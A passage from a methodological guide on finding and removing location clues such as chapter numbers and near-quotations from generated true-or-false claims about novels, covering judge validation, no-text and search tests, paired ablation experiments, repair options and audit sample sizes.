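People also have to check the judge against their own labels. *ReGround* used a model to remove cases in which the evidence the authors cited was not in the submitted paper, for instance because they had only promised to add it. On 300 cases labeled by people, the model had 97% precision and 93% recall. The researchers had expected high precision because such cases contain telltale phrases, such as "we will update". Judging location clues would be harder if the patterns had already removed the items with telltale phrases.

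The rate of agreement with people can be very misleading when faults are rare. In the SPARK study, a model and experts agreed on whether a question was self-contained in 293 of 300 cases (97.7%). But the experts found 294 of those questions self-contained, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 294 times. The published totals also imply that fewer than half of the model's objections were right. If the model caught *t* of the six faulty questions, it missed 6 − *t*, so the other *t* + 1 of its seven disagreements with the experts were good questions that it rejected. The questions had already passed several filters, which helps explain why so few faults were left to find.

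Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge that approves everything gets 0. SPARK's totals are compatible with a kappa from about 0 to 0.62, depending on *t*. In the SagaScale benchmark study, Du and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 on 100 hand-labeled samples, but their judge was marking answers to questions about novels, not looking for clues.

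To check a judge that detects location clues, two people should label a sample independently before they see the judge's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. The number of items with clues matters more than the sample's total size. If 15% of 300 items contain clues, recall depends on only those 45 items. A judge that detects 40 of them has a recall of 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 95%. Adding items that the patterns flagged would supply more clues, but the designer would then have to weight the results to estimate the rates for the whole set.

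### An error budget

To see how good detection needs to be, suppose a set has 1,000 items, of which 150 (15%) contain clues. The detector flags 90% of those items and wrongly flags 4% of the others. These numbers are invented, although 15% is close to the rate in the CLIPPER audit of claims written from whole books.

The detector flags 169 items, of which 135 (80%) contain clues. Of the 831 items it does not flag, 15 (1.8%) still contain clues. With the illustrative 18.2-point gain used earlier, the amount that clues add to the average score would fall from 2.7 points to 0.3.

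The same detector looks much worse on a cleaner set:

| Items with clues, out of 1,000 | Clues flagged | Good items flagged | Flags that are right | Clues among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 135 | 34 | 80% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 38 | 54% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 39 | 32% | 0.2% |

When a generator rarely breaks the rules, the same detector has fewer clues to find and slightly more good items to flag by mistake. Two-thirds of its flags could then be wrong, in which case discarding every flagged item would remove more good items than bad ones.

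A second detector has this problem from the start, because the first has already removed most of the clues. Suppose a model judges the 831 unflagged items from the first row, catches 60% of the remaining clues and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would find 9 of the 15 clues and raise about 24 false alarms. The share of clues among the items that neither detector flagged would fall from 1.8% to about 0.8%, but only 27% of the new flags would be right. A person would need to read only 33 items to separate the correct flags from the false alarms, which is little work for keeping the 24 good items.

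## Testing whether items can be solved without a real search

Pattern and overlap filters examine an item's wording, so they mostly find the kinds of clue that a designer expected. Another approach is to make the task harder and check whether the item can still be solved. A designer can take the book away, replace the model with a simple word search, or give a human reader less than a minute. Each test reveals different faults, and the most common test cannot reveal location clues.

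### Taking the book away

In a no-text test, a model answers the items without the source text. If it does well, either it remembers the book from training or the wording of the items reveals the answer. Pham and colleagues ran two versions of this test on the CLIPPER test claims. In the first, they gave three models each claim with the book's title and author. In the second, they gave the models only the claim, both before and after training them on other CLIPPER claims.

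| Model | Claim, title and author | Claim alone, before training | Claim alone, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 21.7% | 22.9% |

These are pair accuracies, so guessing gives 25%. The last column is good evidence that true and false claims do not differ in style. The trained models had thousands of similar claims from which to learn any such difference, yet none scored clearly above 25%.

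The zeros are harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues take them as a sign that memorizing the books would not help with the task. But a model that guesses at random would not score zero on hundreds of pairs, so it must have given the same answer to both claims in each pair, or no usable answer. Llama and Qwen also did better without the title and author than with them. The most likely explanation is that the first prompt made them unwilling to guess. If so, the test would have hidden whatever they remembered.

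A designer can avoid this problem by showing the model both claims in a pair and asking which is true. Guessing then gives 50% accuracy, and a tendency to answer "false" has no effect. The designer should also run the test on the strongest models available, since a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has memorized much less of a famous novel than a leading model has.

### Why the no-text test misses location clues

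A location clue does not help a model that does not have the book. "In Chapter 11" does not indicate whether the White Rabbit acts as a herald or a juror, and the false version of a claim usually contains the same chapter number. Even if every claim in a benchmark named a chapter, a model could still score only 25% on a no-text test.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, distinguished cues that work only when the model also sees the context from cues that work without it. They studied both kinds in COPA, a test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. With eight training examples, their model scored 79.1% on items whose answer choices alone contained a cue and 77.4% on the others. The gap was far larger for cues that depended on the question, at 83.0% against 55.7%, and testing only the answer choices would have missed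 it.

The cues in that study pointed to the right answer, whereas a location clue points to the evidence. A test that removes the context misses both kinds of cue, because it also removes what they refer to.

### How two 2026 benchmarks use the test

*XL-DocBench* shows each question to a judge model without any of the document. It rejects the question if the judge could infer the answer from general knowledge, from details such as the document's title, or from the question's wording. The paper describes this filter as its largest single source of rejections but does not report how many questions the filter removed. In total, *XL-DocBench* rejected 2,031 candidates, including 585 that experts had already approved.

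A second test in the same benchmark removes only part of the text. The generator writes each question from several chapters or sections, and a judge checks whether someone could still answer it with any one of them missing. If so, the makers discard the question. This ensures that each question needs evidence from several places, but a question that names all of those places would still pass.

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SeedRG, a method that goes further and changes the facts. SeedRG takes an existing question and its supporting documents and replaces the names with invented ones of the same type. For example, a question about the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony. A model then tries to answer the new question three times without the documents. If any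 attempt is right, the program chooses new names and repeats the test.

Liu and colleagues do not report how many questions failed this check. They do report how many of the finished questions three newer models could answer without the documents:

| Source of the questions | Original questions | Newly generated questions | SeedRG questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31–50% | 18–31% | 1–14% |
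| 2WikiMultihopQA | 39–63% | 35–42% | 6–13% |
| QASC | 75–82% | 32–53% | 14–17% |

The middle column resembles the CLIPPER experiment with whole books. The prompt for those questions required that nobody could answer them without the documents, but the models still answered between 18% and 53% of them. Here too, prohibiting such questions in the prompt did not remove the need to check for them afterward.

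The low scores in the last column do not prove that the questions are good. Given the right documents, GPT-5 answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43.2% of the SeedRG versions. Some of the original score came from memory, but such a large drop suggests that the changes also made many questions harder or damaged them. A no-text test therefore needs a second test that gives the model only the evidence, to confirm that the item still has an answer.

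Changing names may also work less well for novels. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels whose main names had been replaced for another benchmark. The model recognized the original books and identified the changes.

*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, is the best source for a rejection count. It had three models try to answer 1,604 questions without the files, then removed the 190 (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly.

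The choice of rule matters for true-or-false items. A model that guesses at random has a 58% chance of getting a claim pair right at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.75³), so SeedRG's rule would discard more than half of the good pairs. A rule that rejects a pair only if all three attempts are right would discard 1.6% of them by chance.

### Using the item as a search query

A search test replaces the model with a program that cannot reason but still has the book. The program uses the item as a query, ranks the book's chapters by the words they share with it, and records whether a chapter with the evidence comes first. An average CLIPPER book has 23 chapters, so a random pick would succeed 4.3% of the time if the evidence is in one chapter, and twice as often if it is in two.

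The program can rank the chapters with BM25, which gives rare words much more weight. In a common version, the weight of a word that occurs in *n* of a book's *N* chapters is:

weight = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

*Alice in Wonderland* has 12 chapters. A word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0.04, while a word that occurs in only one, as "herald" seems to, has a weight of 2.16, about 55 times as much. The formula also accounts for how often a word occurs in a chapter and how long the chapter is, but one rare word can still outweigh everything else in a claim, so this test is good at catching near-quotations and unusual nouns.

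The program is much worse at catching chapter numbers. If the book's heading is "CHAPTER XI", the "11" in a claim matches nothing, and the word "chapter" has almost no weight because it occurs in every heading. The program would need to convert all numbers to one form first. Even then, a pattern search is a simpler way to find chapter numbers.

No one appears to have published this test for generated claims about novels. The closest results come from Kuehlkamp and colleagues, who used passages of about 250 tokens instead of chapters. BM25 ranked a correct passage first for 36.3% of the generated questions about Wikipedia articles, even after filtering, and for 22.7% of readers' questions about scientific papers. The two sets concern different documents, so the gap may not be due to who wrote the questions. A fairer comparison would use human-written and generated claims about the same books.

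*FormBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching patents, offers similar evidence. BM25 ranked second among the systems tested on both of the benchmark's collections. *FormBench* describes this as unsurprising, because the queries came from the passages and were expected to share their words.

### When an easy search is not a fault

Some good items are easy to find. In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues tested this with NoCha claims, which come from human readers. They divided each book into excerpts of about 285 words, ranked them with BM25, and gave GPT-4o only the top 5, 25 or 50. The table shows its pair accuracy on the 121 pairs sorted by evidence scope, with the number of pairs calculated from the percentages:

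| Evidence scope | Pairs | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 15 | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| One passage | 48 | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Whole book | 58 | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

GPT-4o judged 7 of the 15 sentence-level pairs correctly with five excerpts, about 1.4% of an average book in the collection, and 11 with 50 excerpts, about 17% of a book. These claims were easy to search for mainly because they named particular people and events, as a claim has to. The whole-book pairs remained difficult even with 50 excerpts, because judging them takes more than finding relevant passages.

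These figures measure the accuracy of answers, so they do not show how often BM25 found the right passage. They also do not show that, across all 1,001 pairs, GPT-4o with five excerpts judged 90.0% of the false claims correctly but only 33.7% of the true ones. When it did not see the evidence, it usually answered "false".

Exact terms are also common in real searches. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared search methods on questions like those employees ask about company documents, which often contain precise names and terms. BM25 beat a search based on meaning by 10 to 12 points, even after the questions were paraphrased. A benchmark for such searches would be less realistic if it avoided every exact term. The editing prompt for *XL-DocBench* seems to reflect this, since it removes unnecessary section numbers but keeps at least one phrase that helps with retrieval.

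A high rank is therefore a reason to review an item rather than reject it. The designer can delete one phrase at a time and repeat the search. If deleting "with a trumpet in one hand" moves the right chapter from first place to tenth, that phrase was what put the chapter first, and a person can decide whether the claim needs it.

*Retrieval or Holistic Understanding?* (Yang, 2024) describes a related method that measures how much text an item requires. It gives models random short spans of a document and records how often they solve the problem at each span length. The method then estimates the shortest sufficient span and the number of such spans in the document, which separates look-up questions from those that need most of the text. It does not detect location clues, because a chapter number does not shorten the necessary span or help a model that already has that span.

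### Readers with forty seconds

People can take a search test too. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, describe a benchmark of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about articles and stories averaging 5,159 tokens. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming or by searching for a word, so they tested each one on hurried readers:

1. A reader sees the question and its four answer choices, but not the text.
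2. The reader presses a button to reveal the text and has 40 seconds to skim it or use the browser's search function.
3. The text disappears, and the reader has five more seconds to choose an answer.
4. Five people do this for every question. If most of them are wrong but readers without a time limit get it right, the question counts as hard, and its writer earns a bonus.

The hard questions made up 49.9% of the final set. When Pang and colleagues later tested new readers without a time limit, the readers answered 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones correctly. Most hard questions were therefore fair, although slightly more of them may have been ambiguous than of the easy ones.

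Readers judged that hard questions required at least a third of the text only slightly more often than easy ones did (26.1% versus 21.7%). The time limit thus measures how quickly someone can reach an answer, which depends on inference and wording as well as on how widely the evidence is scattered.

This test would catch a clue that BM25 misses. A person who reads "in Chapter 11" will go straight to that chapter, whether the heading uses "11" or "XI". A person can't usefully skim a 90,000-token novel in 40 seconds, so a correct answer would usually mean that the reader had found something to search for, remembered the book, or guessed.

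Guessing is a bigger problem with true-or-false claims than it was in *QuALITY*. If all five readers guess, a majority will be right on about 10% of questions with four choices, but on 50% of single claims. The test also costs much more than generating the claims. At *QuALITY*'s rates, five hurried readers cost about $1.80 per question, while a CLIPPER claim costs five cents. The test is therefore practical for a sample of a few hundred claims but not for 19,000.

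### The same claims with and without their clues

None of these tests measures how much a location clue helps a model that has the whole book. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) comes close by comparing four conditions on the same examples: no evidence, the full text, passages from a search, and the evidence alone. It does not include a condition that gives the model both the full text and the location of the evidence.

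To fill this gap, a researcher could collect claims that contain clues and write a second version of each that removes only the clue. The *Alice* claim would lose "in Chapter 1" and "in Chapter 11" but keep the rabbit hole, the court and the herald. Each model would then judge both versions in separate conversations, with the full book each time. A person should confirm that the shorter version is still clear and has the same correct answer.

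Some claims cannot be included because removing the chapter number would change their meaning. In one NoCha claim, for example, a narrator gives no hints about how the first victim dies until Chapter 11.

The analysis should compare a model's answers to the same claim with and without the clue, because claims vary greatly in difficulty. Claims that the model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, show no effect. The analysis should then count how many claims change from wrong to right when the clue is present, and how many change from right to wrong. If clues do nothing, the two numbers should be about equal.

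### How many claims the experiment needs

Let *g* be the share of claims that change from wrong to right when the clue is present, and *h* the share that change from right to wrong. The number of claims needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 × √(*g* + *h*) + 0.84 × √(*g* + *h* − (*g* − *h*)²))² ÷ (*g* − *h*)²

If *g* is 20% and *h* is 5%, the clue raises accuracy by 15 points, and the formula gives (0.98 + 0.40)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 85 claims. Smaller effects require many more:

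| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain from the clue | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 85 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
| 8% | 3% | 5 points | 343 |
| 6% | 3.5% | 2.5 points | 1,191 |

The lower rows may be more realistic for the newest models. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about long illustrated documents. The best results with all pages were only 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with only the evidence pages. If novels are similar, a clue could add at most a few points to these models' scores when they read the text in one pass. An experiment with 85 claims would probably not detect a gain that small.

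Testing each claim both with and without clues takes much less work than using different claims for each condition. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65% with different claims would require about 170 per condition, or 340 in total.

Detecting a gain also takes fewer claims than measuring it precisely. Suppose that adding the clue changes the answers to 17 of 85 claims from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the clue almost certainly helps. But the estimated gain of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 350 claims.

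These numbers hold only if the claims are independent. The two claims in a pair share their evidence, so counting pairs is safer than counting claims, and claims about the same book may be hard for the same reasons. Kuehlkamp and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole documents instead of single questions when they calculated uncertainty. A researcher could resample whole books in the same way, and should use many of them.

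Finding enough claims should not be expensive. If a generator produces clues at the CLIPPER whole-book rate of 15.4%, about 550 claims would include 85 with clues and cost roughly $39 to generate. The main expense is having models read the books. Testing 85 claims in two versions, with an average-length book each time, takes about 15 million tokens per model. A researcher could instead add chapter numbers to claims that have none. This would supply as many claims as needed, but it would measure the effect on ordinary claims, which may differ from those in which generators put clues.

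### Wrong chapter numbers and missing headings

A gain would not prove that the model used the location, because the extra words might make it read more carefully, or its answers might vary from one run to the next. Running the version without a clue twice shows how much variation to expect.

Giving a wrong chapter number tests whether the location itself matters. Kuehlkamp and colleagues used this kind of control in their search experiment, labeling some passages with their real section headings and others with headings from unrelated documents. The unrelated headings worked no better than no headings, and sometimes worse, so the benefit of the real ones came from their content.

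A wrong chapter number inside a true claim can make the claim false, so the researcher has to put the number on a separate line, such as "Possible location: Chapter 4", and tell the model to judge only the claim. The researcher can then compare results with the right chapter, a wrong chapter and no location. If both numbers help equally, the improvement is unrelated to finding the evidence. If the right number helps and the wrong one hurts, the model is following the numbers.

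Removing the chapter headings from the book, along with its table of contents, shows how the model uses the number. Without headings, "Chapter 11" no longer matches anything in the text. The removal could also make the book harder to follow in general, so the experiment needs all four combinations. The accuracies here are invented:

| | Headings present | Headings removed |
|---|---|---|
| No location given | 50% | 48% |
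| Right chapter given | 65% | 51% |
| Gain | 15 points | 3 points |

In this example, 12 of the 15 points depend on the headings. The other three could come from the chapter number, which roughly indicates position (Chapter 11 of 12 must be near the end), or from the model's memory of a famous book.

Quotations need a different control, because a model can find copied words whether or not the book has headings. The researcher would replace the quotation in the question with a paraphrase of the same length and leave the book unchanged.

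## Repairing flagged items and auditing what remains

A designer who finds location clues can discard the affected items, rewrite them, or generate replacements. For a large set of claims that are easy to generate, discarding and regenerating usually makes more sense, because having a person check a rewritten claim takes far more work than generating another. Rewriting makes sense when good items are scarce, or when removing the flagged ones would change what the benchmark tests.

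### Discarding, rewriting and regenerating

Pham and colleagues generated claims for about five cents each. Karpinska and colleagues paid readers who already knew the books between $1.66 and $2.77 to check each claim. These prices give a rough comparison for 100 flagged claims:

| Remedy | Further cost | What may change in the set | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | None | Fewer claims about events that are hard to identify without a chapter number | None |
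| Rewrite | $166 to $277 for a human check | Little, if the edits are small | Ambiguous claims, wrong labels, new clues |
| Regenerate | About $5 | New claims may concern different events | The generator's usual faults, such as invalid claims (9.1% in the audit of the outline method) |

A model can check a claim against a chapter outline for less than a cent, but it will miss any mistake in the outline.

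Discarding flagged items can bias the set, even though it adds no errors to the items that remain. Balepur and colleagues found that discarding multiple-choice questions with writing errors changed the ranking of models more than discarding questions at random. The 2026 review *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* points out that the remaining questions may also differ in content and difficulty, so the errors didn't necessarily cause the change in ranking. For novels, generators may use chapter numbers mainly for minor events. Discarding claims with chapter numbers would then leave a set dominated by events such as murders and weddings, which are easier to find. The designer should therefore compare the set before and after discarding, by book and by evidence scope.

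Discarding flagged questions avoids having to run the models again. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, withheld 21 of its 380 multiple-choice questions after a review and recalculated the scores of 21 models from their stored answers. It plans to bring back 19 of the questions after revising them. Every model has to answer a rewritten claim again, with the whole book as input each time. For 150 claims about books of average length, this takes about 14 million tokens per model.

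Regenerating flagged claims takes little effort, but a book can run out of good ones. Pham and colleagues had to remove 59.4% of their original claims as duplicates, and the human writers for NoCha found it much harder to think of meaningful pairs after the first 10 to 15 per book. If the generator reads the whole book again and produces clues at the old rate of 15.4%, about 15 of every 100 replacements will also need replacing.

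### How repairs introduce new faults

The review of quality assurance also reports an experiment in which three models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, using a list of each question's writing flaws. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic check found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions.

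Some of those new flaws may be false alarms. BenchMarker, the tool Balepur and colleagues built, flagged them, and even the best model they tested as a judge of writing flaws reached a kappa of only 0.53 against human labels. The task was also harder than deleting a chapter number, because the rubric has 19 rules. Still, removing the original fault doesn't guarantee that an item is sound. Balepur and colleagues give the example of MMLU-Pro, whose makers used a model to write more wrong answers for an older benchmark. This made the questions harder, as intended, but some of the new "wrong" answers were implausible and others were correct.

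Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful procedure in *HLE-Verified*. They reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many subjects. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 whose validity they could not settle. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently, and other experts then chose or combined them, making as few edits as possible. The researchers made no repair that would have changed what a question was meant to test. Each repaired question has a record of what changed and why.

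Average scores rose by 7 to 10 points on the new version, since correct answers to many of the old questions had been marked wrong. Removing location clues, by contrast, should lower scores, if it changes them at all. Lower scores after such a repair are therefore no reason to undo it if the items are still clear and their labels are right.

### Removing the numbers from the Alice claim

The *Alice* claim is easy to repair by deleting "in Chapter 1" and "in Chapter 11", because both events are still identifiable without them. Alice goes down the rabbit hole only once. The Rabbit also appears with the King and Queen in the procession to the croquet ground, but he acts as herald only at the trial. The repaired claim still contains the rare word "herald", which the designer may or may not want to keep.

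Rereading the claim also reveals a possible factual error. The claim says Alice pursues the Rabbit throughout her adventures, but by Chapter 4 she plans instead to return to her right size and find a way into the garden. A strict reader could therefore call the claim false. An editor who only searched for "Chapter" and deleted the references would miss this.

### When deleting the number makes a claim ambiguous

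Other claims depend on their chapter numbers. In an invented example, a novel's heroine, Clara, visits her aunt in Chapters 3, 7 and 12 and her uncle in Chapter 9. The true claim is "In Chapter 3 she visits her aunt", and the false version replaces the aunt with the uncle. Without the chapter number, the false version would also be true, because Clara visits her uncle in Chapter 9.

| Edit | True claim | False claim | Result |
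|---|---|---|---|
| None | In Chapter 3 she visits her aunt. | In Chapter 3 she visits her uncle. | The labels are right, but the number gives the location |
| Delete the number | She visits her aunt. | She visits her uncle. | Both claims are true |
| Use a vague phrase | In this chapter she visits her aunt. | In this chapter she visits her uncle. | Nobody can tell which chapter |
| Describe the event | Clara visits her aunt the day after her brother's wedding. | Clara visits her uncle the day after her brother's wedding. | Works if she visits only her aunt that day |

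Deleting the chapter number does the most harm, because a model that reads the book perfectly will then answer "true" to both claims and get no credit for the pair.

Deleting a chapter reference can change whether a claim is true. "In Chapter 3 she visits her uncle" says more than "She visits her uncle", so deleting the chapter makes the claim weaker. If the original was true, it stays true, but a false claim can become true. With negative claims, deletion can make a true claim false. "In Chapter 5 she does not visit her aunt" can be true while "She does not visit her aunt" is false, because she visits her in another chapter. An editor with limited time should first check the false versions of positive claims and the true versions of negative ones. Deletion can also correct a label, for example when a claim labeled true is false only because the generator named the wrong chapter.

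Replacing a location clue with a vague phrase creates the opposite fault, because the phrase gives too little detail to identify the evidence. *CHaystack* (Li, 2026), a benchmark of questions about Chinese documents, calls this a "vague reference" and removes questions with phrases such as "this image" or "the above figure". Its questions must identify one document among thousands without giving away the answer. *CHaystack* rewrites questions that have clear evidence but sound unnatural, keeping the details that identify the document. A claim about a novel should likewise include details that identify an event, but not where in the book it occurs.

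### How much description to add

Research on fact-checking offers some guidance, because fact-checkers often have to make a sentence understandable outside its original text. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a standalone claim should contain only enough detail to identify what it is about. "Ann Jansson" could be several people, so the claim should say "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer". It should leave out her date of birth and her club, because a checker would then have to confirm those details too.

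The researchers tested this danger with 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. Models added context to the claims, and another model wrote evidence that supported the original fact but left out one of the added details. With a simple prompt, 13.4% of all the claims changed from supported to unsupported. A more restrictive prompt reduced this to 3.9%. The researchers judged that the claims contained too much detail in 72.5% of these cases with the simple prompt and 43.8% with the restrictive one. Because they built the evidence to expose the problem, the figures show how it can happen more than how often it would.

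The description of Clara's visit carries the same risk. If she sees her aunt two days after the wedding, the "true" claim is now false. "After her brother's wedding" would be safer, unless one of the later visits to her aunt also follows it.

A description can also make the evidence easier to find. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, report that rewriting claims to stand alone improved the search for evidence. That helps a fact-checker, but it can make a search test too easy. If the novel has only one wedding, a search for "wedding" leads almost directly to the visit. The editor should rerun the search test on the new wording and, if necessary, describe the event in words that are more common in the novel.

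### Testing whether the meaning has changed

People are not very reliable at judging whether a claim stands on its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim seems complete, but it omits that Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast. A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and wrongly call the claim false.

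They propose instead checking each claim twice, once in its short form and once with all the missing context added. If the verdicts differ, the context mattered. They tried this on claims that four methods had extracted from a chatbot's answers. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of the claims, depending on the method and the search engine.

Matching verdicts for the original and repaired claims are also not enough, because both can seem true for unrelated reasons. "Miller has been described as an architect" could be about Stephen Miller's role in immigration policy, but a search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The same could happen with "She visits her aunt", which either the visit in Chapter 3 or the one in Chapter 7 would make true.

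A designer can adapt the test to rewritten claims about novels:

1. Give a checker the original claim with the book, and record the verdict and the passage that supports it.
2. Give the rewritten claim to the checker in a separate conversation, and record the same two things.
3. Accept the rewrite only if both the verdict and the passage match.
4. Do the same for the other claim in the pair.

If no short description fits only one event, the designer should discard the pair. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction system, likewise leaves out any sentence that is still ambiguous in context.

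### Editing both claims in a pair

The true and false claims in a pair need the same edit. If an editor deletes the chapter number only from the true claim, the number becomes a sign that a claim is false, and a model trained on such pairs could learn to rely on it. The CLIPPER prompt specifies true and false versions of similar length and structure to prevent this kind of giveaway, which a careless repair can reintroduce.

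A program can check the edit by comparing the two claims word by word. If the true *Alice* claim calls the Rabbit a herald and the false one calls him a juror, "herald" and "juror" should be the only difference between the claims both before and after the edit.

Pairs also make it easier to check whether claims are true. Karpinska and colleagues note that comparing a false claim with its true partner quickly shows whether the two are too similar or their difference is a matter of opinion. About 30% of the NoCha pairs include one model-written claim, and the team edited some of these claims to make sense on their own. New readers who checked 152 of the NoCha claims agreed with 148 of the labels.

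### When the chapter number belongs in the item

Some items test the chapter number itself. According to one NoCha claim about the mystery novel *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, the narrator hints at the killer's identity from the start but gives no hint of how the first victim dies until Chapter 11. The claim is false because the narrator says early on that the idea for the book came from a drink with the victim, who dies of poison.

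Here the evidence lies somewhere in the chapters before the numbered one, so the number does not reveal its location, and a model has to search all of those chapters for a hint. GPT-4o labeled the claim correctly but cited an irrelevant passage in the prologue about a bloodied handprint. Without the number, the claim would be only that the hints come later, and nobody could decide whether that was true.

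People also ask about particular chapters. A student might want to know what happens in Chapter 11, and a lawyer might ask about one section of a contract. A benchmark can include such questions, but it should label them and report their scores separately, because they test whether a model can find and read a passage when told where it is.

In *LongBench Pro*, Chen and colleagues use a similar label, "partial", for the 11 of 25 task types that need only part of the text. Some of these ask about a specified paragraph. In a check of 300 items, the labels for task, language, length and amount of text needed were all correct for 99.3%. But "partial" also covers items whose evidence is in one place that the model still has to find, so a benchmark needs a separate label for items that state where the evidence is.

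### Keeping chapter references in the rationale

A chapter number can give too much away in a claim but is useful in the claim's rationale. Pham and colleagues found that the rationales from their outline method were much easier to check because they named chapters. They used a model to check whether every event in a rationale appeared in the outline, and 98.5% of the rationales for true claims passed.

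Before deleting "Chapter 11" from a claim, an editor should make sure that the rationale contains it. If the edit changes how the claim describes an event, the rationale has to change too. It is safest to store the rationale in a separate field that never enters the tested model's prompt. The published benchmark can still include it for people who want to check the answers.

### What the two CLIPPER audits can establish

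After the repairs, someone has to read a random sample of the items. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many items contain explicit references. In the CLIPPER study, 8 of 52 claims written from whole books contained them, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 28% by the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate uncertainty for small samples.

The audit of claims written from outlines found none in 66. To see what that rules out, suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance of finding no clues in *n* independent claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

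*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/66) = 4.4%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of claims, which here gives 4.5%.

The difference between the methods is unlikely to be due to chance if the claims are independent. The probability that all 8 explicit references among the 118 claims would fall in the whole-book sample by chance is (52/118) × (51/117) × … × (45/111), or about 0.001.

But the claims are not independent, because both samples come from the same six novels. One claim with a chapter number may have led the generator to write others like it about the same book. If all eight came from a single novel, the evidence is one book that had clues with one method and not with the other, which would happen by chance half the time. If the whole-book method produced clues in all six novels, the outline method would do better on every one by chance only 1 time in 64. Pham and colleagues did not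 publish the counts by book, so the strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases.

The same problem affects the 4.4% limit. Statisticians often adjust for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of claims per book and ρ measures how similar claims about the same book are. With 11 claims per book and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 66 claims count as only 33 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 4.4% to 8.7%, or from about 840 to about 1,650 of the 19,000 released claims. The six novels are also not a random sample, and no formula can correct for any differences between them and the other 473.

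### How many items to read

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of items contain clues, an auditor has to read about 300 and find none. The exact number is 299, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. Each clue that turns up means reading many more:

| Clues found | Items needed to show a rate below 5% | Items needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
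| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The auditor should choose the sample size in advance. If an auditor reads 299 items, finds a clue, and keeps reading until the results look good, the benchmark has had several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Spreading the sample over many books solves most of the problem with independence. The CLIPPER collection has 479 books, so an auditor could read one claim from each of 299 books. The auditor wouldn't need to know the books, because anyone can spot a chapter number and a program can list the phrases that a claim shares with its source. At half a minute per claim, the audit would take about two and a half hours. Checking whether the claims are true would be impractical with this sample, because that requires knowing the books.

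The sample also has to be random. The *BioEVAL* reviewers checked 20 questions that almost no model had answered correctly and 20 that every model had, and decided that 21 of the 40 needed revision or removal. That was an efficient way to find bad questions, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many of the other 340 are bad.

Rewritten items need their own check because they are more likely than the rest to have new faults. If there are only one or two hundred, it is best to read them all. The random sample can then come from the items the detectors did not flag, since any clues the detectors missed will be there.

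### What a benchmark's makers should report

A short appendix could contain everything that a reader needs to judge the problem:

- the generator, its full prompt, and whether it read the source text or a condensed version;
- what counted as a location clue, and in particular whether near-quotations and chapter titles did;
- how many items the detectors flagged, and how many of those the makers discarded, rewrote, regenerated or kept as exceptions;
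- the original and new wording of every rewritten item;
- how the makers chose the audit sample, how many items and books it covered, and how many clues of each type they found in each book;
- the upper limit on the remaining rate, even if the audit found nothing;
- each model's score before and after the repairs, with a version number for the set.

Pham and colleagues published their prompts, the size of both samples and the overall counts, which is more than many benchmarks offer. They could have added one line breaking down the eight explicit references by type and by book, which would have resolved several questions about where those references came from.

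### What a reader can check

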